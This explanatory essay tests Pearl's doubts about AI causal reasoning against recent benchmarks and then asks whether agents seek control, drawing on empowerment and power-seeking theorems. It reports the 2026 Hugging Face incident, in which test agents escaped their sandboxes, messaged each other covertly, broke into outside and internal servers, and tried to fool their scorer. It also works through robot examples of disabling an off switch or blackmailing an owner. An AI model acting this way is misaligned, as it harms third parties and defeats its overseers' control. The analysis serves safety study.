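When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard set-up, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them. On 96% of levels, it used fewer actions than the median human tester.

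Astra's better-known score of 99.9% comes from the set-up that preserves its reasoning between requests. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing it with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard set-up. With the extra memory, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for Sol. Memory also limited Astra in the repair task. Part of what looks like weak causal reasoning in these tests may be the difficulty of investigating a problem while losing most of the record of earlier work.

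The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% is strong evidence that some language-model systems can now learn from their own interventions. Astra acted, saw the result and used it to plan actions it hadn't tried. Pearl said that reinforcement learners can infer nothing about untried actions, and a player with that limit would use far more actions than people do.

But the games leave out the problem that Pearl's ladder begins with. Nothing changes between moves except through the player's own action, so the player doesn't have to ask whether a hidden cause produced both its choice and the result. It also has no misleading records from earlier players who acted for their own reasons. Many games also have an undo key. If such a game has no hidden randomness, the player can take a move back, try another from exactly the same position and see what would have happened, which a doctor can't do with a patient.

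Practice on similar tasks may account for some of the progress. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that AI models had effectively trained on the two earlier versions of its benchmark, because one model used the right code for the puzzle colours without being told it. Developers could have trained newer models on many games resembling ARC-AGI-3. The private games would still be new to these models, but more familiar than the designers intended.

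### What would pass Pearl's test

Each of the newer tests covers part of Pearl's raw-data test, in which a system must work as a scientist without articles to copy from.

| Test | What makes recall unreliable | Is there hidden confounding? | Best language-model result | Simple comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Random variable names | No | 100% (GPT-6 Astra) | A statistical program succeeds in 299 of 300 trials |
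| Chen and colleagues, repairs | Random causal roles | In some worlds | 53% find a working repair (GPT-6 Astra) | A script finds one in 51% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | New games without words | No, since only the player acts | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up) | Random play fails after the first level |

These results rule out the simplest version of Pearl's claim, that language models succeed at causal problems only by repeating answers from the internet, because no article contained the answers to these problems. The results don't show that a language model could take over a cancer study. When causes are hidden and records are misleading, the best system does about as well as a short script. It almost never handles two independent faults, and patients usually have more than two things affecting their health.

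The recent improvement doesn't settle whether Pearl is right to doubt scaling, because models have changed in more than size. Developers now train them to carry out tasks, which lets them act and learn from the results. If that training explains the progress, Pearl was right that text alone wasn't enough, but wrong if he expected language models to remain confined to it. Tools also complicate the question, because a language model that writes a program to analyse its experiments is already close to Pearl's proposed combination of statistical learning and a calculus of interventions, except that the model itself chose to use the calculus.

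None of the newer tests measures reasoning on the top rung. A good test would be to describe the earlier trial, in which treatment left average survival unchanged, and ask whether a patient who died after treatment would have lived without it. A system repeating familiar phrases might answer that the treatment makes no difference, but the correct answer is that the trial doesn't provide enough information to know. If the examiner then supplied the missing equation, with invented names throughout, the system should be able to calculate the answer.

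For the other two rungs, researchers could run each world of the repair task in two versions, one with every control in its real-life role and one with random labels. The difference in success would measure how much the system relies on what people have written. If Pearl is right, stronger models will do better with the real names, but with random labels they will only match the script and will still fail when there are two causes. It would count heavily against his view if a language model clearly beat the script under random labels, repaired both faults and explained them correctly, without being told how to design the experiments.

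## Whether capable agents come to seek control

According to Pearl's crib argument, a machine curious enough to be intelligent will want to control its surroundings, including people. LeCun denies that any machine will want this unless engineers build in the desire. Pearl describes the urge only in words, but in 2005 the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv exactly defined something very similar, which they called empowerment. Pearl used the same word on The Peterman Pod, where he said a robot baby would need "this illusion of empowerment" before it could rest.

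### Control measured in bits

Empowerment is the most information that an agent's actions can carry about what its sensors will pick up later. For a single step, as *Empowerment* (2013) defines it,

E = max I(A; S),

where A is the action and S is the next sensor reading. I(A; S) is their mutual information, which measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the reading. The unit is the bit, the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. "Max" means that the formula uses whichever way of choosing actions gives the highest figure.

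Suppose a robot in a hall has to leave through one of four doors, each leading to a different room. Its choice can produce four results, so its empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 4, or 2 bits. If its owner locks two of the doors, only two results remain and its empowerment falls to 1 bit. If every door led to the same room, or to a room picked at random, its empowerment would be zero.

A robot that maximises empowerment therefore has a reason to take the keys. Even a veto that the owner rarely uses reduces the robot's empowerment. If she leaves the doors unlocked but stops the robot on a random 10% of its attempts, it has 1.8 bits of empowerment instead of 2.

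But the robot could do better than getting rid of her. Suppose it could also make her fetch any one of eight objects.

| Situation | Distinct results | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| The owner has locked two doors | 2 | 1 bit |
| The owner is gone and the doors are open | 4 | 2 bits |
| The owner opens the doors and fetches whatever the robot demands | 32 | 5 bits |

The robot would prefer an obedient owner to an absent one, as in Pearl's comparison to pets.

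The measure also distinguishes controlling people from predicting them. In the earlier example of the house robot and its owner's evenings, the robot has no empowerment if it only knows his routine. It has about 0.32 bits if he decides on a whim and it can lock him in, and 1 bit if it can blackmail him.

Empowerment measures what an agent could do, whether or not it does it. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls it a measure of possibility rather than of actual reward. A robot with the keys to every room would have high empowerment even if it stayed in the hall all day. So a machine could seek power over people without wanting to order them about, and LeCun's point that machines don't crave prestige wouldn't rule this out.

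Few machines could maximise empowerment exactly. An agent with four possible actions at each step has more than a million possible sequences of ten actions. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) notes that true empowerment usually takes too much computation to calculate exactly, so programs approximate it. Empowerment counts only influence that the agent can perceive, so a robot could raise its score by adding a camera.

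*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) calculates the empowerment of a human who shares an environment with a robot, treating the robot's behaviour as part of that environment. A machine that maximised its owner's empowerment would have a reason to leave her in control. But the measure doesn't account for how important a choice is. Choosing among eight soups counts as 3 bits, while choosing whether to switch the machine off counts as 1.

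### Babies and star machines

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has long used Pearl's causal models to explain how children learn. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025), which Gopnik co-wrote, connects those models with empowerment. An agent gains empowerment when its actions make a predictable difference, which requires the kind of relation Pearl calls causal. Yiu and colleagues therefore argue that seeking empowerment leads an agent to a better causal model, which in turn increases its empowerment.

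Empowerment also avoids a known weakness of simpler forms of curiosity. A machine rewarded for new information can get stuck watching television static, which never repeats itself. Static offers no empowerment because the machine can't affect it.

Research on infants gives Pearl considerable support. In Carolyn Rovee-Collier's crib-mobile experiments, babies kept kicking even when they only glanced briefly at the mobile to check that it still worked. They also alternated between kicking and lying still, which moved the mobile less but showed them what difference kicking made. In related studies, babies smiled and cooed when their own actions produced an effect, but not when the same effect happened independently of them. Rovee-Collier concluded that control itself "seems to have become the reward".

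Yiu and colleagues tested older children and adults with three imaginary machines that turned one star into another. The first always made a star of the same size, whichever slot the original went into. The second made a big, medium or small star to match the size of the slot. The third made stars of random sizes. By the formula, only the second machine gives its user any empowerment (about 1.6 bits), because the choice of slot doesn't affect the size of the star in the other two.

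The participants were 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults. When the experimenters added an extra-small slot to every machine and asked for an extra-small star, 46% of the children and 81% of the adults chose the correct slot on the second machine. When asked which machine they would keep for making new things, 49% of the children and 75% of the adults chose the second.

The children chose differently when asked which machine they wanted to keep for play. Only 31% chose the second, and they split about evenly among the three. Pearl's argument is about play, so this result counts a little against it. Children of that age seem happy to play with a machine they can't control. But choosing a machine on a screen is not much like playing with one, and five-year-olds have already learned a lot that babies haven't.

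Children can learn causes from other people's experiments as well as their own. A 24-month-old who sees someone turn on a light by pushing a toy car into a block will push the car into the same block. If the car moves on its own, the toddler looks towards the light but doesn't try to turn it on. By age four, children can work out what to do from such correlations alone. A machine might likewise learn causes from people's experiments, as Bengio's Scientist AI would. However, Yiu and colleagues think four-year-olds' ability to use correlations this way depends on what they learned earlier from actions.

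Their paper also shows where curiosity could become dangerous. An agent can gain empowerment by learning how the world works, as a scientist does, or by changing the world so that it responds better, as an engineer does by fitting a pedal to a car. Yiu and colleagues think building a better causal model is by far the most effective way to gain empowerment. That is plausible for toys, but an owner who decides on a whim will remain unpredictable however long the robot studies him. The robot would gain more empowerment by changing him, and nothing in the formula discourages that.

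### Goals that favour open options

A machine might seek control even if nobody rewarded it for curiosity or empowerment. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in many environments, the best behaviour for most goals is to keep options open. They represent a goal by giving each state of the world a number for how good it is, and assume that the agent finds the behaviour with the highest total.

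Suppose a robot can let someone switch it off, which leads to one final outcome, or keep running and choose among three others. If no two outcomes are equally valuable, there are 24 ways to rank the four, and in 18 of them the best outcome requires the robot to keep running. The robot therefore avoids being switched off for three-quarters of these goals, although none of them includes survival. If it could reach 99 outcomes by staying on, the figure would be 99%.

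Turner and colleagues define power as how well an agent could do, on average, across many possible goals. For example, a robot might be able to choose among three outcomes while it is running. If the value of each outcome, including being switched off, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best of the three is worth 0.75 on average, while being switched off is worth 0.5. The robot therefore has more power if it keeps running, even before anyone chooses a goal for it.

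The full theorem applies when the agent gives enough weight to the long run and the environment has the right symmetry, which roughly means that the larger set of options contains a match for everything in the smaller set. The theorem compares each goal with shuffled versions of itself, so it doesn't assume that goals are uniformly random.

The theorem is about optimal agents, and nobody knows how to train one for anything as complicated as a company's computer network. Training reinforces whatever behaviour earned rewards, which may leave a system with habits instead of a goal it pursues perfectly. Turner himself has warned against using the result to predict what training will produce. In a 2022 sequel, he and Prasad Tadepalli extended the argument to many decision procedures that are not optimal, as long as changing a few settings can redirect them towards different outcomes.

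Developers also don't choose goals at random. A company that trains a model to accept being switched off is trying to produce one of the quarter of cases in which it does. The theorem suggests that these cases are the minority, but not that the training will fail.

The number of options open to a robot also depends on how people react. Suppose a robot could bring about 100 outcomes while its owner can switch it off. If it disables the off switch, it gains 10 new outcomes but loses 60 of the old ones because she stops helping it. If each of the 110 outcomes is equally likely to be the robot's favourite, it has a reason to disable the switch in 9% of cases and a reason to leave it alone in 55%. In the remaining cases, disabling the switch makes no difference. This protection would disappear if the robot became capable enough to manage without her.

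The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow challenges the argument more broadly in *Instrumental Divergence*. Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, had claimed that machines with very different final goals would all want to preserve themselves, improve themselves and acquire resources. Gallow imagines a perfectly rational machine with randomly chosen desires and finds that it would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and give it more choices later. He doesn't find a general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concludes that the tendencies he does find at best weakly support predictions of catastrophe.

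Pearl's view keeps some support despite Gallow's result. If people make a machine's future uncertain or limit what it can do, controlling them could leave less to chance and give the machine more choices. Whether those benefits would outweigh the risks of taking control depends on the machine's actual goals, which we can't learn from either theorem.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes without internet access, where most of them were supposed to work alone. To measure what the models could do, it had turned off some of the safeguards its public products have.

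Some agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service, and others found a way onto the internet. Hundreds then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release.

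Investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report.

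The trouble began with tasks that many agents couldn't do. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board were among those 198. Some were impossible because agents could not reach the flag using the specified flaw.

Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. They spent the next few days trying to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues. OpenAI had never switched on the check they expected, so an agent could have passed by submitting its flag.

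METR's AI tools classified the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials more generally | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
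| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. Its investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes described the agents too charitably. The large differences in the table are probably real, but the smaller ones may not be.

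### Curiosity about the examiner

The agents' interest in the scorer resembles Pearl's argument from curiosity. They didn't understand an important part of their surroundings, so they experimented on it. An agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so it couldn't watch its own scoring. Some agents therefore left automatic alerts that could send information about the scorer to the others afterwards. One alert revealed part of the command that started the scorer. Pearl would expect an automated scientist to run this kind of experiment, although these agents were studying how their own work was graded.

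The agents' theories were sometimes wrong, which also fits Pearl's account of how the need for control leads people astray. Some noticed that their sandboxes occasionally reset, decided the resets followed a pattern and warned others to prepare for the next wave, which didn't arrive when they predicted. The agents also launched their attack because of a check that didn't exist.

But Pearl's baby explores because it is restless until it feels in control, while these agents were trying to pass an evaluation. Of the 66 that sought infrastructure or credentials more generally, at least 63 also sought information about the scorer. One of the investigators wrote about the incident for Planned Obsolescence, and a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's repost suggests that the problem may be simpler than it looks. In the commenter's view, the system was trying very hard to complete its task,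 and communicating, hiding information or influencing the evaluator became useful ways to do that.

That explanation accounts for most of the evidence, but some agents drifted away from their tasks. OpenAI reports that they stopped considering what would help them pass and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. One wrote, "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." Turner's theorem may explain this, because access to computers is useful for almost any goal. A more ordinary possible reason is that OpenAI trains some agents to work together. It believes the unauthorised cooperation began as an extension of that training.

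The agents did not behave as if each wanted to preserve itself or maximise its empowerment. Many volunteered for experiments that could ruin their chances or end their runs. One still had a very large computing budget when the others persuaded it to stop early so that they could learn about the scorer. It reasoned that its prospects were probably close to zero already. An agent that valued its own future options would have been much harder to persuade, though the experiments increased what the group could do.

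The agents also showed little interest in controlling people. In every case METR saw where agents discussed falsifying the records of their actions, the aim was to deceive the automated scorer. One agent gained access to an email account and considered writing to a researcher to ask for data. It raised the concern that this might count as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access) and asked the other agents for permission. METR reports that ethical concerns stopped them from going through with it, whereas such concerns would not have stopped Pearl's blackmailing robot.

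Those concerns rarely stopped anything else. More than 90% of the agents that had been on the board for several hours before the attack took part in it, though many had written that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task. One agent concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart the company's machines.

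ExploitGym's instructions required the agents to use one particular flaw and warned that they would fail if they used anything else. The agents pursued the goal OpenAI had given them, but by means it had ruled out. This counts against LeCun's claim that agents which broke out of tests did exactly what people asked them to do.

### A motive learned in training

OpenAI's account also suggests a cause that neither Pearl nor LeCun emphasises. During a training run that contributed to the main model, agents became more likely to search for hidden files, inspect system settings and test the limits of their tools. Training rewarded some of this behaviour because it helped them get good scores. Unauthorised communication also became more common. The agents could have learned to seek access because it improved their scores, without a built-in desire for it or a general urge to explore.

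LeCun is therefore right that the urge to seek control doesn't automatically come with intelligence. But engineers can put it there by accident, despite his assurance that they won't, if they reward results without noticing how a system achieved them. A motive learned this way may be easier to remove than the one Pearl describes, since developers can change what they reward. However, OpenAI missed this case even though it had already invested heavily in preventing such cheating.

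Researchers could help distinguish the explanations by telling a new group of agents exactly how they will be scored and letting them report an impossible task without penalty. If agents break into systems only to pass, they should have no reason to do so here. If they seek exploration or access for its own sake, some should still break in. METR's investigation didn't cover how the agents would behave under different circumstances, and its staff couldn't run the main model. OpenAI says it has deactivated and encrypted that model and barred its own researchers from using it. Researchers could still run the experiment on GPT-5.6 Sol.

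### How well people contained the agents

OpenAI eventually stopped the agents, but it had several earlier chances to do so. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

- On 12 May, an agent left the first known message for other agents.
- In late May, an internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access, but the staff who handled a security incident in July didn't know how important they were.
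- On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the internal service they were using. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests.
- On 8 July, agents set up a new message board.
- On 11 July, they gained control of servers at Hugging Face.
- On 13 July, Hugging Face shut them out, and agents turned back to OpenAI's own network.
- On 19 July, they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. A security alert the same day led the company to investigate and begin stopping the tests.

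Luck may have helped. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time. METR thinks something outside the agents probably ended their runs but doesn't know what. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", though it says the events didn't affect its customers' data or its products.

Other companies soon reported their own incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that Meta has made a similar admission.

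An OpenAI agent doing research also broke into a national health database in Australia, according to ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, and the public learned of it in September. Carlson (2026), in *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents*, mentions access to Australia's Medicare statistics reporting service. This sounds less alarming and may be a more exact description of the same target. He also says agents have altered a third party's database.

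IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* gives a broader count. By 30 October, the security company Manifold had listed 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators hadn't intended. Manifold sells protection against such incidents, so it has an interest in drawing attention to them. It found that companies fully disclosed the cause in only 24% of cases. For most of the rest, outsiders can't tell whether an agent was cheating on a task, following a badly written instruction or gaining access it didn't need.

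The Hugging Face agents came from the line of research that Pearl considers a dead end, and he was "torn" about whether the delay it causes is good. They evaded their makers for weeks without being a new species, and nothing in METR's findings suggests that they wanted to dominate anyone. OpenAI could still end their runs once its staff understood what was happening. A machine that wanted to keep control, as Pearl imagines, would have tried to prevent that, but many of these agents gave up their own runs to help others pass a test.
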